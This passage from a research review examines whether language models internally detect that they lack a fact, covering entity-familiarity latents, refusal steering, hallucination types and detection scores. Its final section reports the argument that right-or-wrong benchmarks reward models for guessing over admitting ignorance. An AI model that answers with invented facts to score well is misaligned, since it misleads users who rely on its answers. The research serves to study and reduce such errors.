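The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity latent missed nearly half the songs in the two Gemma models. Some of these misses may not be errors. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the training text may contain some of the titles, and new songs often reuse common phrases.

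In a large collection of web text, the researchers found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between the latents' activations and the probability that the model had given to each token. This counts against a simpler explanation for all these results, which is that the latents track how predictable a name is. A model can easily predict "Men" after "12 Angry", for example, but the words of an obscure title are harder to predict.

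That test is weaker than it looks, because the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat the latent as simply on or off, a difference of one standard deviation in predictability between tokens that activate it and tokens that don't would produce a correlation of only about 0.08. The researchers did find that tokens that activated the unknown-entity latents were somewhat less predictable than others, so predictability may explain part of the signal.

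### Steering with the latents

The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. The chat version was trained further, or fine-tuned, partly to make it decline questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the chat version depends on the same signal by asking it 100 questions about unknown entities while adding a latent's direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question.

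Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, whatever the type of entity, and also a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals then fell sharply, which suggests that the model relies on this direction when it declines. They conclude that fine-tuning used a signal the base model already had.

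The steering was very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the vector it was added to. More strength did not always mean more refusal. When asked where the obscure player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered "Berlin, Germany". With steering at a strength of 400, the model replied that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name.

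The effects in Gemma 2 9B were similar but smaller. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the unknown-entity latent raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but strengthening the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

The signal may also affect recall. Attention consists of many units called heads, and some heads in Gemma 2 2B move an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. One of them extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity latent, the heads attended less to the name, even if the model knew the entity. Strengthening the known-entity latent had the opposite effect. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons. The second-best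 latent did so in nine.

If this is right, an unfamiliar name makes the model more likely to decline to answer and less likely to retrieve what little it has stored about the entity.

The latents had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know the player...?", Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made "yes" less likely for known entities, and strengthening the known-entity latent made it slightly more likely for unknown ones.

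Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict wrong answers. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, left out the questions it declined, and measured its activity just before it began to answer. Their best latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent activates on statements that something is undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

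This latent comes closer to detecting a missing fact, because the researchers measure it after the model has read the whole question. But the 0.73 score combines wrong answers about known and unknown entities. Models make more mistakes about unfamiliar entities, so a latent that tracked only familiarity could also score above 0.5.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) suggests how such a signal could stop a model from guessing. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a tool related to a sparse autoencoder, and they call the tool's learned parts features. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses other features and the next word of the reply.

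Their first case is Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". This is sensible for a text predictor, since such a sentence almost always ends with a sport. When a user asked the same model in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

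In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a stronger group of "can't answer" features pushes it to apologise. Features that fire in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be the model's default. The parts of Batkin's name also activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group further.

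Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. In this circuit, the model declines unless it recognises the name, so it doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unfamiliar.

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features while the model answered the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

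#### Two researchers and their papers

A second pair of questions shows how the circuit fails. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, the model declined, replying that he might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper. This is a good reply to a question about an obscure real person. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active, as they were for Batkin. Activating the "known answer" features made the model invent a paper.

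When asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the features that would have made the model decline. When the researchers suppressed these "known answer" and "known entity" features strongly enough, the model declined.

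The name "known answer" is therefore misleading, because these features can fire when the model doesn't have the right answer. Because the model recognised Karpathy, it wasn't cautious about his papers when it should have been. Koriat and Levy-Sadot's participants made much the same mistake about Yale. They were confident about its location, which they didn't know, because the name was familiar.

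The weaker activation for Karpathy could mean that the features partly reflect how well the model knows the answer, or only that the model is less familiar with him than with Jordan. The error may also be a failure of recall rather than a missing fact, since Karpathy has written papers and the model may have stored the title of one.

#### How far the circuit extends

Anthropic's researchers report several results that don't fit this view neatly. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

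The features that make a model decline to answer also respond to things other than ignorance. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2025) describes a prompt that led Claude to play a preschool child. Playing this role made an "I don't know" feature more active, even though Claude could normally answer the question.

Declining may not be the default in every model, either. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after its training ended. It got 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 were about the recent events, and nearly every question about those events mentioned a year. The model never declined a question about an obscure fact, although it got two-thirds of those wrong.

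Kazei concludes that answering is the default in this model and that a cue such as a recent date triggers refusal. He searched all 32,768 latents for one that marked wrong answers in general, but found only latents for topics, phrasing and answer format. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly. Refusal rates can't show which circuit produced them, but the contrast suggests that the default depends largely on how developers train a model after pretraining.

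### Replications and criticism

Later studies have confirmed that models' internal activity separates known from unknown entities. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The best single latent, again in the middle layers, had an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe reached 0.89, though the difference was not statistically reliable. The signal therefore also appears in a larger model and can be detected without a sparse autoencoder.

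Researchers have also built methods on this kind of signal. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted directions associated with invented facts about unknown entities and used them to steer models. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, trained the benefit of such steering into a model, so that it needs no steering while it answers.

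Whether models use the signal is much less certain. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found another latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that fired on 88% of fake entities and no real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model declined to answer. The directions that detected fake entities were also nearly perpendicular to the one that produced refusals. Many of the fake names, such as "Norlandia", were obviously invented, which may have made them unusually easy to detect.

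Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the latents that Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B and reproduced the main results. On 800 entities not used to choose the latents, the known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the chat model decline 79% of questions, up from 33%.

They then tested steering at strengths that occur naturally. Setting the unknown-entity latent at the end of each name to a value near the top of its normal range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, far outside that range, raised them by 12 points. A vector that large may affect parts of the model that ordinary changes in the latent do not.

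Another experiment used 148 pairs of questions, each with one question about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, and swapped the latents' values within each pair. Without any swap, the model declined 28 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Swapping the unknown-entity latent's values reproduced only 12% of this gap in the questions about known entities and removed 7% of it in the questions about unknown entities. For the known-entity latent, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was statistically reliable.

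Che and Li also compared the model's answers when questions used an entity's common name and when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. The model answered correctly 11 percentage points more often with the common name. Copying the whole vector from the end of the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of this difference, but copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none of it. The vector therefore contains whatever makes a familiar name useful for recall, but this latent doesn't carry it.

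Che and Li got better results when they repeated the swaps with a broader measure of familiarity, the average vector for unknown entities minus the average for known ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this direction reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated. In Gemma 2 2B, it reproduced 27% of the gap, and removing it eliminated 61%.

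These swaps changed the model at only one token, so they may understate how much the model depends on the signal. Che and Li show that this can happen, using a different direction that is known to control whether a model refuses instructions. Removing that direction at one token lowered refusals by about 5 percentage points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction everywhere when they edited the weights, which may be why they saw a much larger effect. The evidence against these latents being the main switch is therefore strong at the end of the name but weaker for the model as a whole.

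### Self-knowledge and the labels

Ferrando and colleagues say their results suggest that models "might have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. They add that this signal does not necessarily imply any other form of self-knowledge and may be specific to the recall of facts.

Even the narrower claim depends on their labels, which mix familiarity with knowledge. A model can usually answer more questions about famous entities than obscure ones, so the names in the "known" group are more familiar and the model has also stored more facts about them. A latent that only tracked how often a name appeared in training could separate the two groups almost as well as one that tracked whether the model could recall anything about it. Brzezinka's study suggests that familiarity and recall can vary separately. The signal that distinguished famous from fabricated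 athletes was about equally strong in every model (an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98), but the number of famous athletes that models answered correctly about, by the strictest marking, ranged from 0 to 19 out of 42.

A model can also lack facts about an entity labelled as known. Ferrando and colleagues collected six attributes for films, including the director, genre and duration. They count a film as known if the model gets two of them right, even if it gets the other four wrong.

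The name's position in the sentence also limits what these latents can show. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify which fact to supply. These models build the vector at each token only from that token and the text before it, so at the end of the name nothing in the model can depend on whether it knows the director in particular. Latents chosen at that point can reflect at most how much the model knows about the film as a whole. After the words "Barack Obama", the known-entity latent would have the same activation whether the rest of the sentence was about his birthplace or the name of his first dentist.

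## The view that the signal marks familiarity, not knowledge of the fact

The latents that Ferrando and colleagues found fire at the end of a name, before the model has read which fact the user wants. Cheang and colleagues also looked at the model when it has read the whole question and is about to answer. They argue that even then, the model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is drawing on what it has stored about the person. A model that does so can still give a wrong answer, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace.

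Cheang and colleagues first posted their study in October 2025 as *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, and concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states at all. In the version published in July 2026, they claim only that these states "mainly" reflect recall rather than truthfulness. The weaker claim fits their results better.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the name

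The researchers took facts about people from Wikidata and turned them into prompts such as "The name of the mother of [person] is". They used only four kinds of fact (father, mother, spouse and date of birth), because each has a single answer that a model can't easily guess. They left out citizenship, for example, because a model can often guess it from the person's name. Llama-3-8B completed 12,293 of these prompts and got 3,506 right, or 29%.

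They then sorted the 8,787 errors by how much each answer depended on the name. They blocked attention from the tokens of the name, so that the model could no longer use it when predicting the answer, and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much its predictions changed. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a token before and after the block, and *m* is their average, the divergence is ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*). It is zero if nothing changes and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if the two sets of predictions have nothing in common.

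Suppose a model gives "Ann" a probability of 0.9 as the mother's name, and blocking the person's name lowers this to 0.5. If we treat all other names as a single option, the divergence is 0.10. If the model is unsure from the start and blocking the name only moves "Ann" from 0.50 to 0.55, the divergence is 0.001.

The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as the threshold. Errors above it are associated hallucinations, in which the model relied heavily on the person's name, and errors below it are unassociated hallucinations. Llama produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. Mistral-7B, the other model they tested, produced 1,284 associated and 7,655 unassociated.

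This threshold is demanding because many correct answers must themselves fall below the average for correct answers. Yet the first version of the paper justifies it by assuming that correct answers inherently depend on the subject. An "unassociated" answer may therefore still depend on the name, but less than a typical correct answer does.

### What happens inside the model

Cheang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error with correct answers at each step of the recall process that Geva and colleagues described. In the middle layers, the vectors at the person's name were about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, but about the same length for associated hallucinations. Earlier research found that names that appear more often in training tend to produce longer vectors, so the difference probably reflects how familiar the person is to the model.

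In the middle layers, attention carried about as much information from the name to the end of the prompt for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and less for unassociated ones. As a result, by layer 25 the last-token vectors for different people had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but still about 0.5 for unassociated ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When little information about the person reaches the last token, the vector there mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which is the same for everyone.

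Unassociated hallucinations therefore form a cluster that is easy to recognise. On a standard measure of how well two groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, they scored 0.40 against correct answers, while associated hallucinations scored 0.002. The models' predictions showed a similar pattern, with probability spread over many possible names for unassociated hallucinations but usually concentrated on a few for correct answers and associated hallucinations.

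### Detecting the errors and training models to refuse

To test how this affects error detection, the researchers trained probes to distinguish correct answers from one kind of hallucination at a time, using 1,000 examples of each. They also tested two simple measures that need no training. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama.

| Detector | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
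|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vectors at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last-token probe gave similar results for Mistral, with 0.63 for associated hallucinations and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed did no better, with 0.62 and 0.84 in both models.

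Associated hallucinations and correct answers overlap substantially but not completely. The first version of the paper called the two "indistinguishable", but the last-token probe's score of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is clearly above chance. The probe would still be a poor detector of associated hallucinations. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it caught 60% of them while wrongly flagging 32% of the correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, the figures were 87% and 8%.

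Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to decline. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, each paired with its original answer. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The trained model was therefore no more likely to decline a question that had led to an associated hallucination than one it had answered correctly.

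When trained on associated hallucinations instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions of the same kind and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. The researchers attribute this to the diversity of the vectors, which gives the model no common pattern to learn. But they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, in a single pass through 2,000 examples. Heavier training might do better, especially since the probe shows that some usable difference exists.

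### How a pooled score hides the weak group

Studies of hallucination detection often report one AUROC for all errors. This can hide a detector's failure on associated hallucinations, because they make up only 16% of Llama's errors and the rest are unassociated.

Suppose a benchmark contains errors in this proportion and compares each with the same set of correct answers. Because AUROC counts correctly ranked pairs, the pooled score is a weighted average of the two groups' scores. For the last-token probe, it would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89. Someone who saw only this number would think the detector works well, but the pooled score would still be 0.86 if the detector guessed at random on every associated hallucination.

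This calculation is only illustrative, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, whereas a single probe would have to detect both. When they trained probes on a mixture, the probes' scores on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. The calculation applies more directly to the probability of the answer, which requires no training. The calculation gives a pooled score of 0.80 for a measure that is useless on associated hallucinations.

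*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) reports both a detector's pooled score and its score for each group of errors. The researchers sampled three answers to each question and divided the wrong answers into repeated errors, where at least two samples agreed, and errors where all three differed. Their detector measured how much the samples disagreed. On one set of trivia questions, 77% of the model LLaDA's errors were repeated. The detector scored 0.51 on those and 0.96 on the rest, which gives a weighted average of 0.61, equal to the measured pooled score.

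A second model, Dream, repeated its answer in only 30% of its errors on the same set. The detector again scored 0.51 on the repeated errors and did somewhat worse than before on the others (0.88). The same calculation gives a pooled score of 0.77. This score is much higher than the first model's because a smaller share of Dream's errors are repeated ones, which the detector can't detect, and not because the detector works better on Dream.

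### Errors about popular people

It would be easy to assume that unassociated hallucinations concern unfamiliar people and associated hallucinations concern familiar ones. That is only partly true. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by their Wikipedia page views. This is how Llama responded to questions about the least and most popular groups:

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
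|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Nearly all the errors about the least popular people were unassociated, but so were most of the errors about the most popular people (34% unassociated, 14% associated). A model may have stored a lot about an actor's films and nothing about his mother. When it has to name her, it spreads its probability over common first names, much as it would for an unfamiliar person.

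If unassociated hallucinations about popular people resemble other unassociated hallucinations internally, probes should be able to detect many of them, even though the person is familiar. The AUROC of 0.93 doesn't prove this, because it covers people at every level of popularity. Page views alone reached 0.87, so much of the probe's performance could come from detecting obscure people. A direct test would measure the AUROC for popular people only.

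If the probes pass that test, the signal is closer to what psychologists call accessibility than to cue familiarity. It would be weak for the actor's mother if no particular name comes up, but strong for Obama's birthplace if the wrong answer, "Chicago", comes up easily, much as deceptive questions misled Koriat's participants.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about popular entities. The researchers trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models, using the vectors at the answer's tokens. They then blocked attention from the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. The cases where it changed tended to involve more popular entities and to have correct answers. In the other cases, which tended to involve rarer entities, the prediction hardly changed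 even when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only the answer.

This suggests that with popular entities, the probe uses the connection between the question and the answer, as a detector of missing facts would have to. But the probe could use only the strength of that connection, which is also high for associated hallucinations. Luo and colleagues did not test this kind of error separately, so their results don't show that Cheang and colleagues are wrong. The two sets of scores also aren't directly comparable, because one study measured the vectors after the model answered and the other measured them before.

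#### Associated hallucinations and missing facts

An associated hallucination doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. A model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace may have no record of Honolulu, or it may have stored Honolulu but answered Chicago because that association is stronger. Blocking attention to "Barack Obama" would change the prediction in both cases, so the researchers' method would give both the same label.

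The second case can be common. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists in which they had to choose between two candidates. It also asked separately about the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. One version of Claude answered both simpler questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those. These wrong choices accounted for 61% of its errors. Cases in which a model got both simpler questions wrong made up at most 5.5% of errors.

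Choosing between two candidates is a different task from completing a sentence about someone's mother, so these percentages wouldn't apply to the second task. Still, like the errors that Simhi and colleagues caused by rewording prompts, they show why a wrong answer about a familiar person is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. The distinction may also matter to the user, because a second attempt or step-by-step reasoning could recover a stored fact but not a missing one.

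### The circularity of the labels

Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations by what happens when they block attention to the name. Their finding that attention to the name matters as much for these errors as for correct answers is therefore true by definition, as they acknowledge. But they also corrupted the vectors at the name and at the last token, which had large effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and smaller effects on unassociated ones. They regard this as independent evidence.

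The evidence from corrupting the vectors at the name is not very independent of the evidence from blocking attention. Information from the name can reach the last token only through attention, so if blocking attention changes an answer a lot, corrupting those vectors should too.

The label may also select for confidence. In the example above, the divergence was about 80 times as large when the model started with a confident prediction of "Ann" as when it started with an uncertain one. A confident prediction has more room to change, so errors above the threshold will tend to be confident ones. That would help explain why the probability of the answer couldn't distinguish them from correct answers. In Mistral, this probability scored below chance (0.46), so the associated hallucinations were slightly more confident than the correct answers. The threshold alone could produce this, because all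 the associated hallucinations had to exceed it but many correct answers did not.

The probe results are harder to dismiss. The researchers trained the last-token probe to distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers, and it could use any difference in the vectors. The label makes the two groups similar in how much they depend on the name, but they could still differ in other ways. If the models had a clear internal sign that an answer was false, the probe should have found it.

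Darshan and colleagues had a worse version of the same problem. They used agreement between samples both to sort the errors and to detect them, and the two statistics were almost perfectly correlated, so the method itself produced part of the gap between the easy and hard errors. To find out how much of the gap was real, they kept the groups fixed and changed the detector. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, the gap fell from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 when the new detector compared the words of the full responses, and to 0.08–0.26 when it compared their meanings.

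Even these detectors compare several samples, so they still overlap with how the researchers formed the groups. A stricter test used a single sample. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in the words of an answer over many passes rather than from left to right, and the researchers used the model's confidence during these passes as a detector. In LLaDA, a gap of about 0.1 remained on all three question sets. In Dream, the gap was in the same direction each time but reliable on only one set. On the hard errors, this detector scored between 0.60 and 0.79, about the same range as Cheang and colleagues' probes. So one group of errors does seem harder to detect, although circular labels can make the difference look much bigger than it is.

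Repeated errors are not always about familiar things, however. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" three times, although he is a footballer. Noto is not widely known, and the model may have based its answer on his Japanese name. The form of a name can create a strong association even if the model has learned nothing about the person.

### Brzezinka's test with famous, obscure and fabricated names

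Whereas Cheang and colleagues sorted errors after the models had made them, Brzezinka chose the entities in advance and checked whether models' internal activity separated them. As well as the athletes described earlier, he used Polish cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated names in each domain. The famous names included the footballer Robert Lewandowski and the composer Fryderyk Chopin, and the fabricated ones were names like "Roman Lewandowicz". He asked four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence." For cities, the question began with "What is".

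#### Measuring how widely activity spreads

Brzezinka started from the idea that recalling something should activate a few neurons strongly, while making something up should spread the activity over many. He measured this at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, using the activations *a* inside the MLP of each layer. He first converted them into shares, *p* = *a*² / Σ *a*², which add up to 1. He then calculated two measures of how concentrated the shares are:

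- The inverse participation ratio, Σ *p*², is higher when activity is more concentrated. One divided by this ratio gives the effective number of active neurons.
- The entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, is the same formula that other researchers apply to the next token, and is higher when activity is more spread out.

If a layer has four neurons with activations of 4, 2, 2 and 1, the squared activations are 16, 4, 4 and 1. These add up to 25, so the shares are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The inverse participation ratio is 0.46, which means about 2.2 neurons are effectively active, and the entropy is 1.00. If all four activations were 2.5, the squares would still add up to 25, but each share would be 0.25. The ratio would then be 0.25, which means four neurons would be effectively active, and the entropy would be 1.39.

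Real layers have thousands of neurons, and a few of them can have very large activations whatever the input. To stop these from dominating the result, Brzezinka reduced any activation above the 99th percentile to that level. He tried three other settings on the smallest model, and the best layer at each setting still separated famous from fabricated athletes, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.91 for entropy instead of 0.94 or 0.95. Results for individual layers were less stable, and the layer that did best at his chosen setting was no better than chance at one of the others.

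The measures require no training or labelled examples, except to choose which layer to use. For comparison, Brzezinka trained an ordinary probe on each layer.

#### Results across domains and models

In every domain and model, the better of the two measures separated famous from fabricated names with an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the probe reached at least 0.99. The measures also separated famous names from obscure real ones almost perfectly, but they separated obscure names from fabricated ones less well.

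Choosing the best of many layers will produce a fairly high score even without a real signal. Brzezinka estimated how high by shuffling the labels for the athletes 10,000 times and choosing the best layer and measure each time. In each model, 95% of the shuffles scored below about 0.71, and none reached the real score. He also chose the layer and measure using half of the names and tested that choice on the other half, which gave average scores between 0.93 and 0.97. His scores count a difference in either direction, so they show that the groups differ in how widely activity spreads, but not that it always spreads more widely for fabricated names.

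The signal generalizes across types of entity. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another had an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model. The worst results all involved cities. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. Brzezinka suspected this was because the question about cities began differently, so he repeated the test with cities and writers, using the same question for both ("What do you know about...?"). Probes trained on writers then worked almost perfectly on cities, but those trained on cities still did less well on writers, especially in the two larger models, where they scored about 0.82.

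### Recognition without reliable facts

Brzezinka also sampled the models' answers about the famous athletes, five for each, and had another language model grade them by two standards. The strict standard required an answer to be factually correct. The lenient standard allowed incomplete answers if they identified the person and sport correctly and did not invent any important achievements. The table counts the athletes for whom all five answers passed.

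| Model size (parameters) | AUROC for famous against fabricated athletes | All answers correct, strict | All answers correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activity distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet at least one of its five answers about every famous athlete contained a mistake. Typically, the model identified the athlete correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The strict counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the judge could fail an answer that the length limit had cut off, but the lenient counts rise just as clearly with model size.

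Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are separate phenomena that develop differently as models grow. Their separateness is well supported, since the smallest model shows familiarity without factual reliability. It is less certain that they develop differently, because an AUROC can't rise above 1.0, and a familiarity score that starts at 0.95 can hardly improve even if the larger models are much more familiar with the athletes. Brzezinka acknowledges that famous athletes are easy to tell from fabricated ones and that familiarity itself may continue to grow.

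His results for two of Google's Gemma 4 models suggest that the signal follows how familiar the particular model is with the names. These models are less specialised in Polish, and the larger one got only 7 of the 42 famous athletes fully right. The AUROC for separating famous from fabricated names was lowest for athletes and musicians, many of whom are well known only in Poland. Averaged over the four domains, it was 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one, so the signal seems able to increase with model size when there is room.

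#### Errors about famous athletes

Looking only at the famous athletes separates familiarity from reliability more directly. If the signal reflected whether the model would answer correctly, the signal should differ between the athletes the model described correctly and those it got wrong. Brzezinka tested this using the lenient marking and three cutoffs, counting an athlete as correct if at least three, at least four or all five answers passed. With four models, this gave 12 comparisons, eight of which had at least eight athletes in each group.

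In those eight comparisons, the better of the two measures of spread scored between 0.70 and 0.78 in seven and 0.68 in the other. These scores could be due to chance, since shuffled labels often produced scores near 0.70 even with 84 names, and here there were only 42. The probe's scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. It reached 0.80 or more in four comparisons, but in three it scored no better than it had on a single shuffle of the labels. The highest score came from the largest model, but it depended on only nine athletes that the model got wrong. Brzezinka calls this result suggestive, and concludes that he has neither demonstrated a reliable signal of correctness nor ruled one out. A measure based on the spread of meanings across several answers predicted errors better.

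The test also differs from asking about a missing fact, because "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" leaves open which details the model will mention. At the end of that question, the model's internal state may not yet encode a particular championship, and a probe would then have no specific error to detect. Cheang and colleagues' prompts specify the fact, so their score of 0.69 is better evidence about a model's internal state just before it makes an error about a familiar person.

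## The view that models register ignorance but answer anyway

An internal sign of ignorance helps the user only if it affects the model's response. Brzezinka found that the smallest Bielik model had a clear sign for invented athletes but never declined to describe them. On the third view, such failures come from the model's policy, the rule it has learned for turning its internal state into a response. If so, developers need to change what training rewards or add a rule from outside the model, rather than teach models to recognise ignorance.

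### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the main argument for how models come to have a policy of answering anyway. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

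They trace some of these errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that can't tell real birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones. Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

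Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training often fails to do so because developers optimise models for benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

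They propose that each benchmark should state a confidence target, *t*, in its instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.)

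| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.60 | Decline |

The argument shows what the usual grading rewards. It isn't an experiment, and it doesn't show that grading caused any particular model to guess.

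It also assumes less self-knowledge than the third view does. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, describes pretrained models as calibrated but unable to tell fact from fiction. Calibration could be enough for a sensible policy on when to answer. Under the proposed scoring, a model that gets one in ten questions of a certain kind right should decline them all, even if it detects nothing unusual about any particular question.

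Researchers have tried to change the policy through training, with mixed results. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new information reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the incentive more directly by giving models some reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score well. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. These results show that incentives matter, but the experiments included mathematics problems, and being unable to solve a problem is different from never having learned somebody's birthday.

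### How often models decline

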